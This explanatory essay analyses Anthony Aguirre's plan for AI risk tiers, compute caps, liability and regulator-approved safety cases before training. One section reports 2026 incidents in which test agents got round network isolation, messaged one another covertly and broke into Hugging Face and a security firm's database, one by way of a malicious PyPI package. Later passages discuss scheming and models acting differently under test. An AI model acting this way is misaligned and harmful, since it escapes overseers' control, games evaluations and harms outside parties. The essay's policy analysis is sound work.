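# Anthony Aguirre's proposal for regulator-approved safety cases before large AI training runs

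## What Aguirre proposes, and why he wants approval before training

In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems both before a company trains them and before it puts them to use. A company would first have to satisfy a regulator that it could build such a system safely. No company could build a system that exceeded a fixed amount of computation.

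Aguirre is a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to the Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* profile, he also does research in cosmology and is a creator of Metaculus, a forecasting platform. He wrote the essay in his own name. Its opinions are compatible with the Institute's position but do not represent it, according to Keep The Future Human's *Acknowledgements*.

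### The aim, and how the plan grew

Aguirre wants to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. By AGI he means a system that acts over many steps without supervision (autonomy), handles a wide range of tasks (generality) and performs at the level of human experts (intelligence). Superintelligence would be far more capable, and he thinks humans could not control it even in principle. He would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of the three properties or because its makers can guarantee control. Tool AI can be superhuman at a single task, as AlphaFold is at predicting the shapes of proteins. In *Close the Gates*, an earlier version of the essay, Aguirre (2024) estimated that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2023.

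Aguirre's plan began more narrowly, with a November 2023 paper on limits to computation, and the 2024 text still asked mainly for a hard cap. He preferred a cap because limits based on capability or risk would be hard to define and apply. A later draft added a licensing system around the cap. By March 2025 he was calling the cap "a somewhat blunt tool", since computation is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk, and he had added developer liability and tiered licences. The later plan therefore has to define capability and risk, which the early one avoided. In *Chapter 8* of the web edition, Aguirre (2025) distinguishes runaway development towards superintelligence, which he says governments must prohibit using clear definitions, from powerful general systems, which he says they must manage through strong institutions and with many grey areas.

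### Training, inference and safety cases

Current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. In training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the network scores well on some measure, such as predicting the next word of a text. Inference means running the trained network to produce outputs.

Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4. A single top consumer graphics card of that period would need roughly a thousand years to perform half that many operations. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Aguirre roughly estimates that a system like GPT-4 can process text as fast as a person does at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

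A safety case is a document that argues, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation and nuclear power already rely on such documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces them to the nuclear industry in 1965 and lists later adopters, including car makers, healthcare and high-rise building. The claim in a safety case always applies to a specific setting. A reactor design may be safe enough on one site but not on another, and a language model may be safe enough as a passive adviser but not as an agent with access to a bank's computers.

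The March 2025 plan has four parts. Compute accounting would require developers to count and report the computation they use. Compute caps would set legal limits on both the computation that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs. Liability rules would hold AGI developers responsible for harm their systems cause, even if they had taken care, unless they could show that their system warranted more lenient treatment. Under tiered regulation, regulators would grant licences with stricter terms for more dangerous systems, and the terms would cover training as well as deployment.

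### The argument in four steps

Aguirre never numbers the steps of his case for approval before training, but four claims carry it:

1. The gravest risks come from systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence together.
2. A finished system creates pressure to deploy it, and someone may leak or steal it. Building first and judging later is therefore dangerous.
3. Liability alone does not prevent harm on a large scale.
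4. Developers should therefore have to show that a system is safe before they proceed, as makers of aircraft and medicines do.

Aguirre's claim about the three properties is mainly about losing control, and he argues for it from competition. An executive whose rivals let AI make faster and better decisions has to follow them, and so does a military commander, until the human role shrinks to approving whatever the system recommends. Only a system with all three properties could take over so much of the work. This reasoning is plausible for loss of control, but it doesn't cover all of the gravest risks, because a person bent on mass harm may need only a narrow tool. Aguirre concedes this in a footnote, saying that an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. He also grants that many smaller networks, badly connected, could carry all the risks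 of one giant network. A regulator who examined models one at a time might miss those risks.

### The 2026 incidents

Aguirre argues against waiting until a system is built to judge it, because there will be pressure to use something so expensive and a temptation to leak or steal it. A footnote in the 2024 version adds that some systems are dangerous to develop regardless of any later decision about release, such as those trained to break into computers or escape confinement. Events in 2026 supported the footnote's argument more than they supported either of his main reasons.

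On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident in more detail and traces it back to training. In May and June the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, OpenAI had given the agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) no access to the internet or to one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal server for software packages. By 26 May another agent had made that server send requests to the internet for it.

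OpenAI ran the hacking test later, with safeguards reduced so that it could measure what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access, or close to it, on several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June.

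The disclosure led Anthropic, another leading developer, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and in August Anthropic found a fourth among test runs that the first search had missed. A misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left these models connected to the internet, so they did not have to defeat any barrier, though their prompt stated that they had no internet access. In the incident where the model behaved worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between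 a model's conduct and what its makers intend. It later revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly in pursuit of their tasks.

A model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. A licence required only for deployment would not have covered OpenAI's main research model, because nobody planned to deploy it. A check between training and testing would also have come too late to prevent the first unauthorised internet access. The argument about unreleased models does not apply to every model involved, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) identified GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in OpenAI's first disclosure, as already publicly available.

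The incidents give little support to Aguirre's arguments about theft and commercial pressure. Neither company reported that anyone had stolen a model. OpenAI locked its research model away, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It had also paused a different pre-release model after that model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI showed restraint in these cases, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do with a finished product it only suspected was unsafe. A company gives up far less by locking away a prototype than by shelving a product that customers are waiting for.

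Many of the precautions missing when the break-ins happened were ordinary ones. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI found that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests. Aguirre wants authorities to approve a safety and security plan before a company trains AGI below the cap, and a regulator could require both precautions in that plan. But a regulator could also impose them as standing rules for every laboratory, without approving individual runs, and the incidents do not show which approach is better.

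They do count against any stronger demand that a developer show in advance how a model will behave. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, even though the auditors had access to the trained models.

OpenAI meanwhile imposed something like Aguirre's requirement on itself. With its largest run on hold, it was training and testing at smaller scale to gather evidence of alignment before going ahead. But the company decides when that evidence is good enough, whereas Aguirre's plan would give that decision to a public authority.

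### Why liability is not enough

Aguirre calls liability "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public. He complains that ordinary negligence suits take years, that fault is hard to trace in systems nobody fully understands, and that the resulting fines barely affect a large company. The stricter liability rules he proposes would address some of these problems. A more basic limit would remain, because damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer many times over costs it no more than one that would bankrupt it once.

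Even so, he expects a lot from liability in the short run, because a legislature could clarify it at once, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. He hopes that companies facing liability will decline to build AGI until they can make it controllable, and he wants courts to have the power to halt dangerous work. If the threat of damages works as well as he hopes, a licence adds less than he suggests. But the threat probably would not work that well on executives who sincerely think a disaster unlikely, who are the people a licence is meant to restrain.

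This is a good argument for a rule that acts before harm occurs, but a rule that applied only at deployment would do that too. To justify requiring approval before training, Aguirre must also argue that a system is dangerous once it has been trained, even before it is deployed.

### Aircraft and medicines

Aguirre compares AI regulation with aviation and drug regulation in one sentence of the essay and a footnote. He calls the two American regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), imperfect but vital to their industries' success, and uses them to argue that dangerous industries need regulators with real power. He addresses the burden of proof separately, in his remarks on liability, where a developer has to show that a powerful model is safe enough not to count as abnormally dangerous.

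Makers of aircraft and medicines do bear such a burden, but later in development. An aircraft company builds and flies prototypes before the FAA certifies the design, and a drug company can synthesise a new compound without FDA approval. Neither regulator's main decision resembles permission to start training.

Drug regulation does have an earlier checkpoint that suits Aguirre's purpose better, though he doesn't mention it. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and its trial plan, and the agency can block the trial. The check comes when people outside the laboratory would begin to bear the risk. For an AI model, that point is deployment if training endangers only the developer, but it is the start of training if the model can reach the open internet while still in training, as OpenAI's did in May 2026.

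The other weakness in the comparison, which is harder to fix, is that AI has no settled tests like those for aircraft and drugs. Engineers know roughly what loads a wing must bear and can bend one until it breaks, and a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build evaluations that give a representative picture of how an AI system will behave in use. Before training, there is also no model to examine. Aguirre observes that more computation reliably improves a model's scores on well-defined measures, but that the new abilities it brings are hard to predict. A developer could offer a regulator only indirect evidence: the planned computation and data, the behaviour of smaller models, and the arrangements for containment.

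Aviation did not start with good tests either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a key belief in safety-critical engineering that people can often foresee and avoid catastrophic accidents by attending closely to process and learning from near-misses. AI developers now have near-misses to learn from, and Anthropic has added tests modelled on its own near-misses, though it thinks other gaps are likely. *Frontier AI Auditing* also cites the growth of independent product-testing laboratories as evidence that demand can eventually produce qualified assessors, who are scarce in AI today. All this takes time and depends on early accidents being small enough to survive, while Aguirre's argument is about accidents that might not be.

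In the draft that introduced licensing, Aguirre wrote that superhuman general-purpose systems "may never satisfy such an analysis", because their effects might prove too unpredictable or uncontrollable. The licence would then work as a ban until the science improved, which is the outcome he wants. People who expect large benefits from such systems, or doubt that they threaten human control, have reason to object that if nobody can obtain a licence, the requirement is a ban and Aguirre should defend it as one.

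## Which systems need approval: the risk tiers and compute thresholds

Aguirre sorts AI systems into five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4, which determine what the regulator requires of developers. Developers need permission to start training only for RT-3 systems. No one may train an RT-4 system until governments agree to lift the compute cap. Much of the plan therefore depends on the boundary between RT-2 and RT-3, and developers have to know which side a system falls on before they train it.

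### Three tests and five tiers

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give a test for each of the three properties, with examples that pass and fail. A system is strong in autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, carry out many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots pass this test, while GPT-4 and image classifiers fail.

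A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this definition, but AlphaFold does not. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, meet this definition, but GPT-4 and Apple's assistant Siri do not.

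| Tier | Trigger |
|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three |
| RT-2 | Strong in two of the three |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) |
| RT-4 | "Any model that also exceeds" 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference |

The first four tiers depend on the properties alone, and computation matters only for RT-4. The wording of RT-4 is ambiguous because "also" could restrict the tier to RT-3 systems that exceed the cap. On that reading, a company could train a weather model with 10²⁸ FLOP and stay in RT-1, with no duties before training. The essay's main text suggests otherwise, since it calls for governments to limit the computation behind any AI model's output. A regulator could apply that limit without judging a model's properties, but it would prohibit the weather model even though the model doesn't threaten anyone's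 control.

AlphaFold belongs in RT-1, since intelligence is its only strong property. GPT-4 is also in RT-1, for generality, though this depends on how "easily" is read in the autonomy test. Soon after GPT-4's release, programmers built AutoGPT, which runs the model in a loop to generate subtasks and attempt them. AutoGPT often failed, but if such unreliable autonomy counts, GPT-4 moves up to RT-2.

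A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, but Appendix D does not rate its intelligence. The car is in RT-2 if it drives at least as well as an expert and in RT-1 otherwise, so a manufacturer that makes its cars safer could have to do more paperwork.

MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. The appendix classes it as general and intelligent, which puts it in RT-2. But it also completes a task of many steps unsupervised whenever it plays a whole game. Unless tasks, like actions, must be relevant to the real world, this game-playing program from 2019 would need approval as AGI. Aguirre almost certainly doesn't intend that, so a legislature would have to tighten the wording.

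By the essay's own example, frontier agents of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, belong in RT-3. They are plainly autonomous and general. Appendix D already lists the much older o3 as strong in intelligence, and both newer models lead the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A developer could still dispute that its model is strong in intelligence, because neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when the group gave them real tasks from its own work, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

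A developer has better grounds for objecting under the main text, where Aguirre defines full AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Appendix D requires only expert level across a broad range of tasks. Legislators would have to choose one of these standards, and the choice could determine whether the next generation of agents needs approval before training.

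### Assigning a tier before training

Appendix D has no procedure for assigning a tier before there is a model to test, although RT-2 and RT-3 both include duties that apply before training. At that stage, the tier has to be based on evidence other than the model's properties.

Planned compute is the easiest criterion to check. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that a developer can estimate training compute in advance and others can verify it afterwards. But compute is a poor guide to particular abilities, which can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and the ability appeared suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The amount of compute also does not distinguish a protein model from an agent that operates a computer.

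Developers can also make forecasts from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, when the model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

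That omission can change a model's tier. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 and GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 149 and 127. Aguirre cites their results on a test of PhD-level science questions, where o3 scored 88%, GPT-4o scored 56% and human experts averaged 70%. On that subject, the two models fell on opposite sides of the expert level that his intelligence test uses, despite their similar loss.

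The training plan is probably a better guide to autonomy. A company that intends to reward a model for finishing long tasks on a computer is planning an autonomous system, whatever its size. Aguirre notes in a footnote that pushing hard on one property tends to strengthen the others, and that it may be hard to keep a very general and capable system from becoming autonomous. If so, a general model's tier depends mostly on whether it will reach expert level.

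A regulator could presume that a new model belongs at least in the tier of the best model its developer has already trained by similar methods, and test the new model again between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The presumption would fail for a developer's first RT-3 model, because its earlier models would suggest RT-2, where registration is enough. If o3 sets the standard for intelligence, the leading companies have probably trained their first RT-3 models already, but the same problem would arise with every company that catches up.

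### The thresholds and how to count

| Threshold | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to a regulator | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Safe harbor from strict liability, at most | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Cap in the March 2025 essay | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Cap in the September 2024 version | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |

The safe-harbor row comes from Appendix C, which sets the safe-harbor threshold at no more than one-tenth of the caps. Reports would begin as documented quarterly estimates and later become cryptographically attested totals attached to each output.

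A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre equates that speed with about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The same cluster would need about 32 years to reach the training cap, while one running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would reach it in about 116 days.

Estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Aguirre also counts fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any other model whose outputs went into the data. A company's published figure could therefore be below the cap even if its total under his rules is above it.

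His rule has the most effect on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the student took another 2 × 10²⁶. Each figure is below the cap, but the student's Training Compute is their sum:

9 × 10²⁶ + 2 × 10²⁶ = 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The student is therefore prohibited, although the teacher is not. A company that trained ten students from one teacher would have to count the teacher's full training compute toward each student. Without this rule, developers could transfer a large model's abilities to small models that appeared to have used little compute.

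In other cases the rule is hard to apply. The count goes back through every earlier AI output until a human has significantly changed the material. Read literally, the rule would add to a model's count the training compute of every AI system that wrote web pages in its training data, a figure its developer could hardly know. Trial models do not count if developers discard them "on the basis of human judgment", so a regulator would have to decide whether they count when an AI system runs the trials and picks the winner.

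The main text also limits all the computation behind an output, whereas RT-4 in Appendix D is based only on training compute and speed. If three models, each trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, contribute to one answer, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the main text's limit even though none of the models is in RT-4. The main text's limit therefore partly covers networks of smaller models.

It would also limit how long an agent could work alone. An agent that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would use up the remaining 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days, if each step depended on the last and no human significantly changed its material in between.

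Between September 2024 and March 2025, Aguirre raised the training cap tenfold and the inference cap ten-thousandfold. The inference figures are not strictly comparable because the 2024 cap applied to the speed of a single neural network. The 2025 cap applies to the computation that all the networks involved put into each new output, divided by the time since the previous output.

Even so, the change made the cap less effective at one of its original purposes, which was to stop the most powerful and general components from running much faster than people can follow. A system like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to keep pace with a person, so the old cap held it to about ten times human speed at most, while the new one would allow at least ten thousand times. But Aguirre estimates that for o3, a reasoning model, to solve the puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI as quickly as a person does, it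 would need around 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is the new cap.

### Computation as a proxy for risk

A fixed compute cap becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable systems followed that trend, he writes, a limit would not be useful for very long. At that rate, the computation needed would fall about 98-fold (2.5⁵) in five years, so a developer could match a 2025 model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP using about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which reporting begins.

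Later estimates lie on both sides of his figure. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses a threefold yearly reduction in required compute, which would bring 10²⁷ FLOP down to about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, required compute fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year, which would bring 10²⁷ down to roughly 4 × 10²⁵ in five years. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and left out reinforcement learning, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

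The cap itself would do little to slow such progress. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original papers' experiments. Even a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them. The estimates omit failed experiments and later validation at scale, both of which can take a lot of compute. But Aguirre's cap is so far above GPT-2's training compute that including them would hardly change the conclusion.

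In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining results that suggest progress may have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. Loss, expressed as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

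LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. A compute cap would have restrained OpenAI to the extent that it used more computation, but would have missed any gain from more efficient training. The loss curve alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

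Some people at the companies would rather measure loss than computation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a shared metric for safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a commenter he identifies with METR, who thinks loss is a better basis for pacing development than computation alone because efficiency gains appear to drive much of the acceleration. Loss reflects those gains, but a limit on pretraining loss would give laboratories an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, a problem that Lorica reports Anthropic raising. Aguirre's count includes both stages of training, so moving computation from one to the other would not help a developer stay under his cap.

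Computation at inference weakens the proxy further. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. A limit on speed does not prevent models from doing this. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each ARC-AGI puzzle. At the reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a hundredth of the cap, it could finish a puzzle in roughly 17 minutes to three hours.

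Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, doubts that regulators could usefully measure inference, because many parties may run copies of an agent in parallel, results from one run can feed another, and agents that keep learning blur the line between training and inference. Aguirre's method of tracing all the computation behind an output covers results reused from earlier runs and continued learning, at least in principle, but not independent copies, because none of them contributes to another's output. Osogami proposes to regulate how long a sequence of actions an agent may take on its own, starting from lengths that experience has shown to be safe. That would address autonomy more directly than counting FLOP would, though a short sequence can still do serious harm if one of its actions is dangerous enough.

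FLOP/s is also becoming a poorer measure of what hardware can do. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's index of inference performance accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw computing speed.

### Whether any model has passed the cap

When Aguirre chose the 10²⁷ FLOP threshold, he noted that no existing system had used that much compute. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is still true. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model with that much compute before June 2027, and will resolve the question using developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates.

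Those estimates can be rough. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the figure low-precision. It inferred the figure partly from the model's benchmark scores. Figures inferred this way can't be used to test whether computation predicts capability, because inferring them requires assuming that it does.

Enough hardware exists to pass the cap. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days would need about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, and perhaps three times as many in practice. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count. It would be surprising if no developer had passed 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, particularly under Aguirre's broad accounting, but this is inferred from chip supply, not from developers' own figures. If one has, the original cap would now prohibit a system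 that already exists, although Aguirre meant to set it above all existing systems.

### An adjustable backstop

Aguirre accepts much of this criticism and replies that the caps are a backstop that governments can adjust. The international agency he proposes could lower them as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could offer safety guarantees close to proof. He wants the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability and the lower tiers to deal with AGI below them. If computation became largely irrelevant, he writes, a more detailed regime based on risk or capability would have to replace the caps.

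This is a reasonable answer to the objection that 10²⁷ is the wrong number, but it would be hard for the agency to carry out. To offset a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, the agency would have to cut the training cap by 60% every year. After five years the cap would have fallen to the reporting threshold and the safe-harbor limit would be ten times lower, so developers could lose the safe harbor at compute levels they did not yet have to report. Each cut could also outlaw models that companies had trained legally and customers were using, and Appendix B has no rule for those models. The agency would have to negotiate every cut with governments whose companies could lose by it, using efficiency estimates that specialists dispute.

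## What a developer must show, and the liability that applies otherwise

A developer whose system stays under the compute cap faces up to two checks, one before training and one before deployment. In Appendix D of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sets them by tier:

| Tier | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
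| RT-2 | Registration with the developer's national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | That authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the bound, plus required specifications |
| RT-4 | Prohibited while the cap stands | Prohibited while the cap stands |

At RT-2, the developer registers its training run with the authority, which has no power to refuse it. The developer's main burden comes at deployment, when independent auditors attack the model both from outside, as a user could, and with access to its internals. The developer also needs approval from national authorities "wherever the model can be used". An online service could block users in countries that have not approved it, but a company that publishes its model's weights cannot, because anyone anywhere can run the model. Aguirre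 does not exempt open-weight models, and he wants assessors to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can.

The RT-3 row omits the independent audits that RT-2 requires, and it doesn't name the authority that approves the safety case. Both are probably oversights, since Aguirre elsewhere bases licences on both safety cases and audits.

### A plan or a guarantee before training

The main text of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets a stricter rule than Appendix D. It requires "quantitative safety, security, and controllability guarantees before development" at the top of the licensing scale. Under Appendix D, an RT-3 developer needs only an approved plan before training, and the full safety case comes before deployment. The two passages would agree if the top of the scale meant systems above the cap, which governments could lift given something close to provable safety.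 But the executive summary requires guarantees before development for the most capable and dangerous systems in general, so the conflict probably remains.

A plan describes arrangements that are in place before the model exists. The regulator would ask how the company isolates its training environments, who monitors the model, how the company protects the weights from theft, and which test results would stop the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives a rough idea of what a plan would contain: technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Inspectors could check most of this on site.

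To give a quantitative guarantee, the company would have to bound the probability of serious harm from a model that nobody has trained yet, using only indirect evidence. On this reading, the rule would prohibit all RT-3 systems for now.

OpenAI proposes a checkpoint between the two, requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, when there is already a pretrained model to test. This would fit practice in other industries, where, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end, arguing that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aguirre's pre-training plan could be the first version of a safety case, with more evidence due at each stage. This is the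 most workable reading of his proposal, though it offers less assurance than the main text does. Permission to train would mean that the regulator trusted the company's precautions, but it would be little evidence of how the finished model will behave.

### What the RT-3 safety case must contain

The central claim of an RT-3 safety case is that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Aguirre defines neither "major harm" nor the level. The developer must also meet specifications for:

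- cybersecurity;
- controllability;
- an off switch that nobody can remove;
- alignment with human values;
- robustness against malicious use.

These requirements depend on one another. For example, an off switch can't stop a thief from running stolen weights on other hardware, so the claim about the switch relies on the claim about cybersecurity.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer can use: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers say it is safe. An RT-3 system works at expert level across many fields without supervision, so the first argument is hard to sustain. The developer has to rely on controls and trustworthiness, which are both harder to measure than inability.

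In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. He has in mind figures such as the mean time between failures of a machine part.

Suppose a developer claims that, ten minutes after an authorised shutdown order, the chance that any copy of the model is still running is below 1 in 10,000. Some of the evidence would concern hardware. Aguirre suggests chips that must frequently renew their permission to compute, so that an operator could stop a model by withholding the renewal. If engineers test this mechanism in *n* independent trials and it never fails, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, which is feasible if a computer runs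 them.

The claim also depends on the model not having copied itself to a machine outside the scheme. The chance that the shutdown fails is at most the sum of two probabilities:

P(shutdown fails) ≤ P(mechanism fails) + P(a copy is running elsewhere)

If the first probability is 0.01% and the best estimate of the second is 1%, the bound is 1.01%, and the 30,000 trials barely affect it. The second can't be estimated by repeated testing in the same way, because every copy of the model has the same weights and so the same faults, which means the trials are not independent. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in use. For now the second number would have to come from expert judgement, and the experts disagree.

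*Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the measured rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. To turn such a rate into a probability of major harm, a developer would also need to know how often situations like those tested arise in use, and how often the result would be serious.

### Whether anyone can produce one

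Aguirre prefers to get strong guarantees from formal verification, in which programmers state a property of a program mathematically and prove that it holds. Keep the Future Human gives the example of proving that a human can shut the program down. Aguirre says such proofs are possible now for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI proof software to make them possible for wrappers (the ordinary code around a model) and perhaps for AI itself. He wants the US government to fund a large effort to develop the technique.

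The case for proving properties of wrappers is good, and much stronger than the case for proving properties of the model itself. For example, a short program that renews the chips' permission could come with a proof that it stops once an operator revokes consent, provided the hardware works as specified. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* predicts that formal methods will struggle with general-purpose neural networks, because their practicality has long been doubted even for simpler software. Better proof software would reduce the labour, but somebody would still have to write "alignment with human values" as a mathematical statement, which nobody has done.

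Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2025 that companies had less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years. His standard was a total existential risk of about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. Meeting it would require strong evidence against scheming and security against the best-resourced state hackers, which he thought no company would achieve in time. Even with very favourable evidence, he could imagine still putting the chance of scheming at 3%, so other safeguards would have to cut the remaining risk about twelvefold. He saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold cut would be infeasible without too great a burden.

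These are one researcher's estimates, and a regulator could authorise a higher level of risk, which would make the case easier to write but less reassuring. Greenblatt's argument also assumes that companies act without much government pressure. He expected no company to pause alone, because pausing for several years would destroy its market position, but he made an exception for a pause imposed on everyone. Aguirre proposes a pause of that kind, so the argument counts more against voluntary safety cases than against compulsory ones. It still implies that a compulsory regime would stop development for years.

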